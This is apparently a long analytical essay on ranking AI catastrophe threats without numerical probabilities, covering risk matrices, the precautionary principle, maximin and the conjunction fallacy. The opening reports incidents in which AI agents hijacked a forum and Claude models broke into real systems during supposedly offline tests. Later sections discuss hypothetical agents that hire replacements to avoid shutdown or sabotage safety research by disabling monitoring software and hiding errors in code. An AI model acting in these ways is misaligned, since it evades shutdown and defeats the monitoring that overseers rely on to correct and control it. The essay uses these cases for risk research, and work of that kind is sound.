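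These incidents had effects outside an experiment, a point on which all 19 studies were weak. They are evidence that agents sometimes go beyond what people want from them, though an agent that does so once is very different from one that nobody can stop. We cannot tell from them how often this happens, because companies may miss cases or keep them private. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki forum.

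Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But its first pass flagged only 9.2 million of them for closer review, mostly by looking for signs of internet access, without which a model could not have broken into anyone's systems. A rate of four in 481 million would therefore greatly understate how often models do this when they have the chance.

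A team ranking the eight properties by their published grades in October 2026 would have put situational awareness last. The hacking exercise had already taken place by then, and the institute's report on suspicious models came out less than two months later.

### Finding the gaps in research

The scores are more useful than the verdicts because they show what is wrong with each study and so what a better one would need. Only one study tested goal misgeneralization, and Uuk and colleagues suspect the behaviour it found may have been random or inconsistent. The results of the two studies of autonomous replication differ partly because one tested many separate steps and the other tested fewer, more complete scenarios. A study that did both could show whether models that can complete the separate steps can also combine them. For situational awareness, which Uuk and colleagues consider the most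 urgent case for better methods, researchers need tests that models cannot pass by having memorized the questions.

A study to fill a gap in the evidence is worth paying for only if its result could change what someone does, which depends on how bad the harm would be and what else could prevent it. Some precautions make sense whatever the result. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sets aside the capabilities and tendencies behind loss of control because researchers understand them too poorly. It recommends controlling where people use AI systems and giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires. On these grounds, a company could stop its agents from hiring outside services even if it doesn't know whether any agent would misuse them.

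If the team still wants to test subcontracting, it can use the scoring rules as a checklist. Suppose it tests one model in one scenario and tells the agent to finish its task no matter what. A positive result would probably be speculative, because the instruction might have produced the behaviour and other models might act differently. The team should use models from several companies, vary the instructions, and include runs in which the agent can hire help but faces no shutdown. If agents hire a replacement just as often in those runs, they are probably delegating work rather than trying to get around a shutdown.

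## What can be decided from a ranking without numbers

Better tests might eventually let the team agree on which threats are more plausible. It would still have to turn that order into a choice. Suppose threats A, B and C would cause losses of 1, 10 and 1,000 units, and everyone agrees that A is the most plausible and C the least. Many sets of probabilities fit that order, including these:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Expected losses from A, B and C | Largest risk |
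|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.0001 | 0.5, 2, 0.1 | B |
| 0.5, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.5, 0.4, 30 | C |
| 0.5, 0.04, 0.0001 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | A |

The agreed order of plausibility doesn't rule out any of the six ways to order three threats by expected loss. For example, if the losses are 1, 10 and 1,000, probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give expected losses of 0.5, 2 and 100, which reverses the plausibility order.

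Which risk is larger depends on how much the scenarios differ in likelihood. B is ten times as bad as A, so it is the larger risk unless A is at least ten times as likely. C is a larger risk than B unless B is at least 100 times as likely. An ordinal judgment can't settle either comparison, because "B is more plausible than C" is true whether B is slightly more likely or a million times more likely.

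### When the order is enough

If the more plausible of two threats is also at least as bad, its expected loss is at least as large, whatever the probabilities are. A team should work on it first if the same effort would remove at least as large a share of its risk as of the other's. For example, an AI agent might sabotage safety research by switching off the monitoring software or by hiding the damage in code too long for anyone to check. If both routes would do the same harm and the same effort would reduce either risk by the same share, the team needs to know only which route is more plausible to decide which to work on first.

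"Share" matters here. If a project would instead lower either probability by one percentage point, it would reduce expected harm by a hundredth of whichever harm it targeted. Plausibility then makes no difference, and the team should work on the worse harm.

Such agreement between rankings is fairly rare. If the rankings of three threats by plausibility, severity and ease of reduction were unrelated, the same threat would come first in all of them only one time in nine. Real rankings probably agree even less often. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that risk managers have already made many serious hazards rarer, so frequency tends to fall as severity rises.

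### Comparing projects case by case

A team without numbers could also compare projects in pairs. It would identify the circumstances in which each project does better than the other, then choose the project whose circumstances are more plausible. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997) studied this rule in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* because it is the obvious one to try when people can rank events by likelihood and outcomes by value but cannot compare the two scales.

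Suppose the results of three projects depend on how fast AI progresses:

| Project | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training officials | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Screening DNA orders | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Monitoring AI agents | Fair | Poor | Good |

The team thinks moderate progress is the most plausible case, slow progress the second and rapid progress the least, but that any two of these together are more plausible than the third. Under the rule, screening beats training because it does better under moderate and rapid progress. Monitoring beats screening because it does better under slow and rapid progress. But training beats monitoring because it does better under slow and moderate progress. Whichever project the team picks, the rule ranks another above it.

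Dubois and colleagues compare this to Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In their example, which has six cases and numerical payoffs, the rule's preferences also form a cycle. At one point, it favours an option whose payoffs average about −1 over one whose payoffs average about 9, because the worse option does slightly better in slightly more probable cases and the rule ignores how much better an option does.

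The cycle disappears if one case is more plausible than the other two together. If that case is moderate progress, screening ranks first, training second, and monitoring last. But then nothing about slow or rapid progress affects the order, so monitoring would come last even if it alone could prevent a disaster under rapid progress.

Shackle's surprise scale has the same effect, because two weaker cases together can never outweigh a stronger one on it. Dubois and colleagues prove that strict preferences based on a measure like this never form a cycle, and that most of Savage's conditions still hold. However, the choice between two options then depends only on the most plausible case in which they differ. If equally plausible cases favor different options, the rule makes no choice. They conclude that the rule either is very indecisive or leads to very risky decisions. In *Qualitative decision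 theory*, a later paper with Patrice Perny, they again find that a purely ordinal approach of this kind is incompatible with probability.

Suppose a threat has a 3% chance of happening. In the other 97% of cases, a project to prevent it wastes money that the team could have spent on something else. The rule favors the option that does better in the more plausible case, so it rejects the project whether the threat would kill ten people or everyone. A homeowner following the same rule would not buy fire insurance, because a fire is unlikely.

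### Precaution without numbers

People who worry about AI catastrophe usually want the opposite, a rule that puts avoiding the catastrophe first. The best known is the precautionary principle, which appears in international treaties on health and the environment. It holds, roughly, that people should act against a possible catastrophe even if scientists haven't established that it will happen. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a version that would restrict any activity with a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for causing a catastrophe. That version uses plausibility to screen activities, but choosing between options also requires some way to compare them.

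The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle cannot guide such choices coherently. In his framework, a decision-maker can rank events by likelihood but has no probabilities, and considers some outcomes bad enough to be "fatal". Suppose two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and neither outcome's likelihood is negligible. Peterson thought that anyone who accepts the principle must at least agree that the option sufficiently less likely to be fatal is better.

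Peterson proved that this precautionary condition contradicts a set of others: the decision-maker can rank all the options, does not prefer an option that is no better in any case, and accepts that a change in the chance of a good outcome can make up for some change in the chance of a fatal one. The main conflict is with the last of these, the willingness to make trade-offs. Suppose a catastrophe is "unlikely" if a company releases an AI model and "very unlikely" if it doesn't. If that difference is large enough, the precautionary condition requires the company to withhold the model, however many diseases it would help cure. Someone who accepts trade-offs thinks enough cures could justify a somewhat greater danger.

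Boyer-Kassem replies that this is no surprise, because the point of the principle is that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh. A person can consistently reject trade-offs and keep the principle. Another reply is that Peterson's proof requires a list of possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can list them. For example, nobody foresaw that the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer.

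One of Boyer-Kassem's replies concerns a leaking nuclear power plant. A repair team can take action X or action Y, and either could kill them. Suppose Y is fatal in one situation, which has a 15% chance, while X is fatal in six other situations, each with a 7% chance, perhaps because six different devices could explode. X then has a 42% chance of killing the team, so Y is safer. But Peterson's condition favors X, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each action, which has a 7% chance for X and 15% for Y. If someone describes the six explosions as a single event, the condition favors Y instead.

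An AI agent with many routes to sabotage would cause the same problem. An order of likelihood doesn't show whether six events are together more likely than a single event ranked above each of them, so it isn't enough for the obvious remedy of adding up the routes. Boyer-Kassem defends adding them up partly by noting that verbal grades can stand for numbers, as when the UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a probability of up to 10%. That seems reasonable, but a precautionary principle changed in this way would no longer rely on a ranking alone.

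Peterson answered in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem defended the objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) has since shown that the conflict arises from very few assumptions, even if some likelihoods, and some harms and benefits, can't be compared with each other. Someone who accepts Peterson's precautionary condition cannot allow even one case where a sufficiently more dangerous option is acceptable because of its other outcomes.

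"Incoherent" is too strong a word for a person who accepts no exceptions, but few people could live that way. Precautions also have risks. Stewart asks whether slowing down AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay better lives for millions of people, and it could do both. In any case, Peterson's condition compares only equally bad catastrophes, so it doesn't help with the team's main difficulty, which is that C is far worse than A and far less plausible.

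### Multiplying scores

Many organisations weigh likelihood against severity with a risk matrix, a grid with grades of likelihood on one side and grades of severity on the other. Its designer colours each cell green, yellow or red for low, medium or high risk. The World Health Organization uses such grids for outbreaks and drinking water. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people recommend risk matrices especially when there is little or no data.

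Some organisations also multiply the grades. Suppose the team scores the plausibility and severity of its three threats from 1 to 3. A gets 3 × 1 = 3, B gets 2 × 2 = 4, and C gets 1 × 3 = 3. These scores put B first whatever the probabilities are, but if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.04 and 0.03, C is 75 times as large a risk as B.

The scores show only the order of the items, so the team could equally well have scored severity as 1, 2 and 10. The products would then be 3, 4 and 10, with C first. If the team instead kept the original severity scores but scored plausibility as 10, 2 and 1, the products would be 10, 4 and 3, with A first.

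Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that they can do worse than chance. Vatanpour and colleagues explain the argument using a grid with two grades, high and low, for both frequency and severity. A hazard counts as medium risk if it is high on one scale and low on the other, and as low risk if it is low on both. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, so more frequent hazards are milder.

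A hazard with a severity of 0.1 then has a frequency of 0.65. The grid rates it a medium risk, though frequency times severity is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.3 has a frequency of 0.45, and the grid rates it a low risk, though the product is 0.135. The same reversal occurs in every such pair, because the product is below 0.125 for all the "medium" risks and at least 0.125 for all the "low" ones. Someone who used the grid to pick the more serious risk in a pair would therefore always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

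Better colouring can prevent the worst errors but not all of them. The blog Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's three conditions: every red risk should be larger than every green one, a small increase in likelihood and severity should not turn green directly into red, and risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets these conditions, with the bottom row and left column green, the top right cell red, and the rest yellow.

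The lowest row contains the least likely threats. All of them are green, however severe, because the row includes probabilities close to zero, and even a terrible harm is a small risk if it is almost impossible. Suppose the team divides each scale into equal thirds, with severity running up to 1,000. A and B fall in the left-hand column because they are much milder than C, and C falls in the lowest row. All three are green, even if C has a probability of 3% and an expected loss 60 times that of A.

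Scales on which each grade is ten times the one before can separate such threats better. Vatanpour and colleagues used a grid with these scales to grade 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The grid correctly placed Epstein-Barr virus, with a calculated risk of 90, above all the infections it graded as low. But the low category covered a thousandfold range of risks, from 0.003 to 3. The researchers found an outright error only after adding hypothetical hazards based on the trend in the real data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, came out as medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 came out as low.

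They recommend using the grids to inform decisions, but not to make them. That seems sensible for blood infections, where the researchers had frequencies to check the colours against, but the AI team would have nothing to check them against. Even people in established industries make mistakes with the colours. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of papers from the oil industry, found that most of the papers had inconsistently coloured grids, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

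Using a grid at least requires a team to decide how much likelihood makes up for how much severity, a decision the case-by-case rule leaves out. The remaining problem is that the grades are too broad. In *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, Dubois and Fargier make a similar point about ordinal methods in general, finding that they either leave options incomparable, rely too heavily on the most plausible cases, or use a scale too coarse to separate the options.

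### Rough limits

Bounds on the probabilities can be enough to identify the largest risk. Suppose the team agrees that A's probability is at most 0.9, B's is at least 0.1, and C's is at most 0.0005. A's expected loss is then at most 0.9, B's is at least 1, and C's is at most 0.5. B is therefore the largest risk, even though no one has given an exact probability. Two members could differ a hundredfold about C, one saying 0.000005 and the other 0.0005, and still agree to put B first.

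Ranges like these express beliefs, and comparing them to familiar chance events can make them easier to judge. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who thinks an AI model has between a 25% and a 50% chance of giving inaccurate information. The evaluator therefore considers inaccurate information at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than heads on a single toss. The team would have to agree that C is no more likely than 11 heads in a row.

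The team can sometimes decide with even less. To put B above A, it only needs to agree that B is more than a tenth as likely as A. To put B above C, it only needs to agree that C is less than a hundredth as likely as B. These comparisons involve numbers, but only the ones the decision depends on. Someone who refuses to say how likely either threat is may still be willing to make them.

Limits on the probabilities also show where more research would help. If B's probability is at least 0.1, the order holds as long as C's is below 0.001. A skeptic who puts C at one in a million and a worried colleague who puts it at 1% can't agree on the order, but they know they need evidence about whether C is above or below 0.001. Whether A's probability is 0.2 or 0.8 doesn't affect which threat comes first, so the team doesn't need to settle it.

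C's upper limit is the weak point because no past cases support it. If it is too low, the ranking could miss the largest risk on the list. The choice of project also depends on how much risk each would remove. If one project would remove 1% of B and another would remove 10% of C, the first removes at least 0.01 units of expected loss and the second at most 0.05, so the limits don't determine which project to fund, even though they show that B is the larger risk.

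### Choosing when the limits overlap

The limits will often be too wide to settle the matter. Suppose the team considers two sets of probabilities for the three threats reasonable: (0.5, 0.2, 0.0001) and (0.5, 0.04, 0.03). It can fund one project, which would halve the probability of one threat. The table shows the expected loss that would remain under each set, and the total loss if all three threats happened anyway.

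| Threat the project addresses | Expected loss left if C is very unlikely (0.0001) | Expected loss left if C is more likely (0.03) | Loss if everything goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.35 | 30.65 | 1,011 |
| B | 1.6 | 30.7 | 1,011 |
| C | 2.55 | 15.9 | 1,011 |

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, but no probabilities. Here it gives no answer, because all three threats could still happen whichever project the team funds, so the worst case is the same. This is likely to be common, since most safety work makes a disaster less likely without making it impossible. If each project instead eliminated its threat, the worst cases would be losses of 1,010, 1,001 and 11, and maximin would favour work on C even if C had only a one in a trillion chance of happening.

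Methods for *imprecise probability* require both the set of reasonable probabilities and the size of each loss. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability assignment in the set. Work on B is best under one of the team's assignments and work on C is best under the other, so both are acceptable, but work on A is not. Some philosophers find this rule too permissive. Stewart describes how Levi and others use a second rule to choose among the acceptable options. The choice then depends on trade-offs first and caution second, which Stewart suggests as a way to avoid the conflict that Peterson found.

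The second rule might be to minimise the largest expected loss that could remain. Work on C leaves at most 15.9 units and work on B could leave 30.7, so the team would work on C. A cautious team might instead want to maximise the expected loss it is sure to remove. Work on A removes 0.25 units under either assignment, work on B at least 0.2, and work on C possibly only 0.05, so the team would prefer B to C, and would have chosen A if Levi's test had not excluded it. A team that agrees to be cautious must therefore still decide whether to limit the danger that remains or to avoid wasting its grant.

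*Robust decision making* starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Analysts at RAND developed it for problems where people cannot agree on the probabilities. They build a computer model of the problem and run each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which an option fails and try to change the option so that it fails less often. After that, they ask the decision-makers whether the remaining failures are likely enough to matter.

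This approach needs a model that links actions to results, a range for every assumption, and a standard for what counts as failure. For many AI threats, nobody has such a model. The analysts also have to avoid treating the runs as a sample of possible futures. Suppose they hold the probability of A at 0.5 and of B at 0.1, and vary the probability of C between 0.0001 and 0.03. Work on C removes the most expected loss whenever C's probability is above 0.001. That happens in 97% of the runs if they space the values evenly, and in 60% if they make each value a fixed multiple of the one before. Neither figure is the chance that C deserves priority, because the analysts chose the spacing. The threshold of 0.001 is the useful result, since it doesn't depend on the spacing.

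### Who sets the cut-off

Maximin avoids probabilities only after someone has decided which outcomes are possible. If the team added an alien invasion that would cause 10,000 units of loss, and some project could rule it out, maximin would favour that project over all the others. Since people can always imagine something worse, the rule needs a plausibility cut-off. Peterson's precautionary condition applies one by ignoring fatal outcomes that are "negligibly unlikely". Boyer-Kassem notes that regulators use such thresholds, and that without one, far-fetched possibilities could paralyse precautionary decisions.

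A cut-off requires the probability judgment that maximin was meant to avoid, and makes that judgment matter more. Suppose the team ignores any threat with a probability below 0.0001 and applies maximin to the rest, and that each project would eliminate the threat it targets. C would get the entire grant if its probability were 0.00011 and nothing if it were 0.00009. Two members who put the probability at 0.00001 and 0.001 would disagree about whether to fund C at all.

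If a harm could happen in several ways, the result also depends on whether people list those ways together or separately. Ten variants of C, each with a probability of 0.00005, would all fall below the cut-off, though together they have a probability of about 0.0005. The team could reasonably set a lower cut-off for worse harms, but lowering it in proportion to the size of the harm amounts to setting a minimum expected loss.

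The difficulty remains when the cut-off is put into words. Subcontracting has a clear mechanism, so it might count as having a "scientifically plausible mechanism", but someone must still decide what counts as scientific. Wilson and colleagues recommend starting with a list of "credible" consequences, usually with help from experts, and including those that have never happened so that nobody overlooks rare but severe ones. That is good advice, but experts can be wrong about what is credible, as NASA's managers were about commercial spaceflight.

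Maximin does not determine who should set the cut-off. A company assessing its own AI model benefits from a high cut-off, which removes threats that might delay a release, while a researcher who studies an unlikely threat benefits from a low one. It would be better for the funder to set the cut-off and publish it before anyone submits threats, and for people with no stake in a threat to judge whether it passes. The funder can also limit the harm from errors by continuing to review threats that fall below the cut-off. A yearly review might take the team a day, far less time than a project, and would allow a wrongly rejected threat to return to the list if new evidence had made it more likely.

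## The conjunction fallacy and detailed AI scenarios

The people who judge whether a threat passes a cut-off will usually read about it in a scenario, and detail makes a scenario easier to believe. But under the *conjunction rule* of probability, two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, so an AI agent can't be more likely to sabotage a company's research by hiding errors in long code than to sabotage it at all. People often judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

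### Linda and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported the classic experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination, and joined anti-nuclear protests as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

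Tversky and Kahneman thought people judged each option by how well it fitted Linda. The error persisted when they tried to eliminate it. When they changed the first option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked which option people would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Doctors made it despite knowing the subject, breaking the rule 91% of the time on average when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms.

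A causal link between two events has a similar effect. In one test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the error when the question combined one man's heart attack with another man's age.

The experiment closest to the AI team's situation took place at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

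*Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the first to mean "a suspension without an invasion". But this also means that no individual forecaster contradicted herself. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low and 0.47% may have been reasonable. Although the experiment can't show which estimate was closer to the truth, it does show that a team comparing a detailed account of one threat with a one-line description of another could easily rank them wrongly.

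Tversky and Kahneman also found that adding a motive makes an act seem more likely, especially if the motive explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind at once. In the subcontracting threat, an agent hires a replacement because its operators may switch it off, and this motive probably meets all three conditions.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people who fail the Linda test are answering a different question. "Probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and the description of Linda would be pointless if people only had to apply a mathematical rule. In one study, 15 of 18 students broke the rule. The researchers then asked the students to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical,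 and 8 of the 18 students picked "plausibility" from a list as one of the meanings they had in mind.

The conjunction fallacy nearly vanished when the question was about numbers of people. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. None of the 20 participants in one study broke the conjunction rule, and 3 of 23 did in another. When people ranked the options by probability, 82% to 88% broke it. Some of that difference arises because people do better when they estimate than when they rank.

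If this explanation is right, the Linda experiment measured judgments of plausibility, which rose when the experimenters added a fitting detail. Asking the AI team to rank threats by plausibility instead of probability would then encourage the error. The explanation fits the forecasters less well, because they chose their answers from a scale of percentages.

Kahneman and Hertwig later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) had separate groups estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, everyone also estimated how many were high school teachers. The average estimate was 25 for bank tellers and 35 for "bank tellers who are feminists", a wording that Hertwig had expected to prevent the error. Without the question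 about teachers, the estimates for these two descriptions were almost the same. In a third experiment, people ranked and estimated six categories, and the error returned with another of Hertwig's wordings.

Asking about numbers of people is therefore most reliable when the same person judges both the broad and the narrow description. A later replication with 1,032 people again found the error for Linda, but not for James, a second character from the 2001 experiments.

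### Money, discussion and other explanations

In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave the two-option Linda question to 361 students in California. Some worked alone, and others could talk to one or two people before answering for themselves. Half the treatments offered $4 for the correct answer. The table shows the share who got it wrong.

| | No reward for a correct answer | $4 for a correct answer |
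|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In groups of three | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. But money seems to have a smaller effect than their results suggest. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that rewards raised the average share of correct answers from 45% to 55%.

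Discussion should help the AI team too, but perhaps less than it helped these students. The students saw both options, and one person who noticed the rule could explain it to the others. A team discussing a single detailed scenario has no shorter version to compare it with, so an error is harder to notice.

Another explanation is that people judge how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008) defend this view in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, but still count the result as a fallacy. Suppose 2% of all women are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers, while among women who fit Linda's description, 1% are bank tellers and 0.6% are feminist bank tellers. The description halves the chance that Linda is a bank teller and triples the chance that she is a feminist bank teller, so it counts against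 the first claim and supports the second. She is still more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller.

The same thing could happen with AI incidents. News that an agent had switched off its monitoring software might support a scenario that starts with that step more than it supports sabotage in general, even though sabotage in general would remain more probable. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) ran four studies that varied the probability of the added detail separately from the support for it, and the results favoured support as the explanation for the fallacy. Other experimenters have found that support has only a weak influence.

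*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes instead that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. If two claims are almost equally probable, these errors will often put them in the wrong order. But errors that are equally large for both claims and equally likely to go in either direction could reverse the order at most half the time, so they can't explain why 85% of people got the Linda question wrong. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) tries to account for such high rates within the same theory. *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) argues that the theory does not fit recent experiments on the fallacy.

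According to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, psychologists still have no generally accepted explanation for the effect. They have reproduced the Linda result many times, but how often people make the error depends heavily on the character, the wording, and whether people see both options. The share of risk researchers who would make it when reading a threat model therefore may not be 85%.

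### Which kinds of plausibility rise with detail

A detail that explains why something happened can make a threat more plausible, if "plausible" means that the threat fits with existing beliefs. For example, readers may doubt that an AI agent would hire another company's agent until they learn that the first agent's operators were about to switch it off.

Adding detail to a claim cannot raise its Dempster-Shafer Plausibility, which depends only on the evidence against the claim. Any evidence that rules out sabotage also rules out sabotage by a particular route, so the evidence against the detailed claim is at least as great as the evidence against the broad one. Tversky and Kahneman note that Dempster-Shafer Belief also obeys the conjunction rule.

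Shackle's surprise scale also obeys the conjunction rule in theory, because a broad event is as plausible as the most plausible way it could happen. But people's actual feelings of surprise break the rule. Tversky and Kahneman observe that it is more surprising to hear that a tennis champion lost the first set than to hear that she lost the first set but won the match. If a team applied Shackle's scale by asking its members how surprised they would be, their ratings could therefore break the rule too.

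Grades based on the quality of studies can also violate the conjunction rule. Uuk and colleagues, for example, gave loss of control a higher grade than one of the properties it supposedly requires.

### Five likely steps and ten unlikely routes

Suppose a threat model for sabotage has five steps. A company gives an AI agent access to its research computers, the agent develops a goal its developers oppose, it gets past the monitoring software, it plants errors that reviewers miss, and the errors ruin an important safety project. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is, as before, only 0.33. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will agree that each is likely and may come to believe the whole scenario, though it is twice as likely to fail at some step as to happen.

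Adding a detail to a threat scenario makes it less probable only if the detail could have gone differently, such as the day of the attack or the trick that fooled the monitor. If sabotage can succeed only when the agent gets past the monitoring, a scenario of successful sabotage that mentions this step is exactly as probable as one that leaves it out.

People can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a threat that has many routes. If ten independent routes to sabotage each have a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. A skeptic who examined the routes separately and correctly found each one unlikely would be wrong to conclude that sabotage is unlikely overall. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities from scenarios favours outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely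 ways.

The 26% figure depends on the routes being independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the agent wants to sabotage anything, and that if it does, each route has an independent 30% chance of success. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now slightly under 10%. Without any information about how the routes are related, the team can only say that the total is between 3% and 30%.

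Long lists of routes can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that slight errors in many estimates can add up to a large one. If someone writes 3% for each of ten routes because smaller numbers feel overconfident, and the true figure is 0.3%, they will get a total of 26% when it should be 3%.

Most threats involve several steps, each of which could happen in more than one way. Suppose each of the five steps in the sabotage story has a probability of 0.8 of happening in some way, and 0.4 of happening in the way the story describes. The story as written then has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%, while the threat it illustrates has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who judged the threat to be as unlikely as the story would underestimate its probability by a factor of about 30.

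### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first published in 2021, is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of an AI threat model by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Carlsmith divided the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave a credence for each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

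| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
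| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the credences. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise it to 12%, and subtracting ten would lower it to 1.8%. But the list makes disagreement easier to examine than a single number does. Two people with very different totals can find out whether they disagree about how soon capable systems will arrive, how hard it is to make them safe, or how well people would respond once something went wrong.

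### The objection to multiplying stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that breaking an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look improbable. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination in August 2015. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and given each a probability of about 50%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%.

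Yudkowsky mainly criticizes people for failing to imagine how much they would learn if the early stages happened. Suppose a threat has three stages, and safety methods are equally likely to be weak or strong. Each stage has a 90% chance of happening if they are weak and a 10% chance if they are strong. Considered by itself, each stage correctly gets 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first stage happens, safety methods are probably weak, so the second has an 82% chance. If the second also happens, the third has an 89% chance. The correct probability of all three is therefore 36.5%, almost three times as high.

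An outcome also may not need every stage on the list, because there may be other ways to reach it. People also avoid extreme numbers. If ten stages each have a 90% chance, the combined probability is 35%, but someone who writes 75% for each to avoid sounding overconfident will get less than 6%. A skeptic can lower the result further by adding stages. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that such arguments may sound especially persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy.

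Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman disagreed, because he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had gone well, and had left out other routes only because they seemed much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. This is a fair request, because Trump's nomination is only one case, and Yudkowsky chose it after seeing how it was going. Traders in the March markets also knew how decisively Trump had won the early contests, which Silver could not have known in August.

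The formula is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's credences do, so the objection is that he may not have raised them enough to account for those premises. It isn't obvious that assuming the earlier premises should always raise the probability of a later one. If AI systems had already caused $1 trillion of damage, this would suggest that safety methods were weak, but it would also frighten governments into acting, which could make the next premise less likely.

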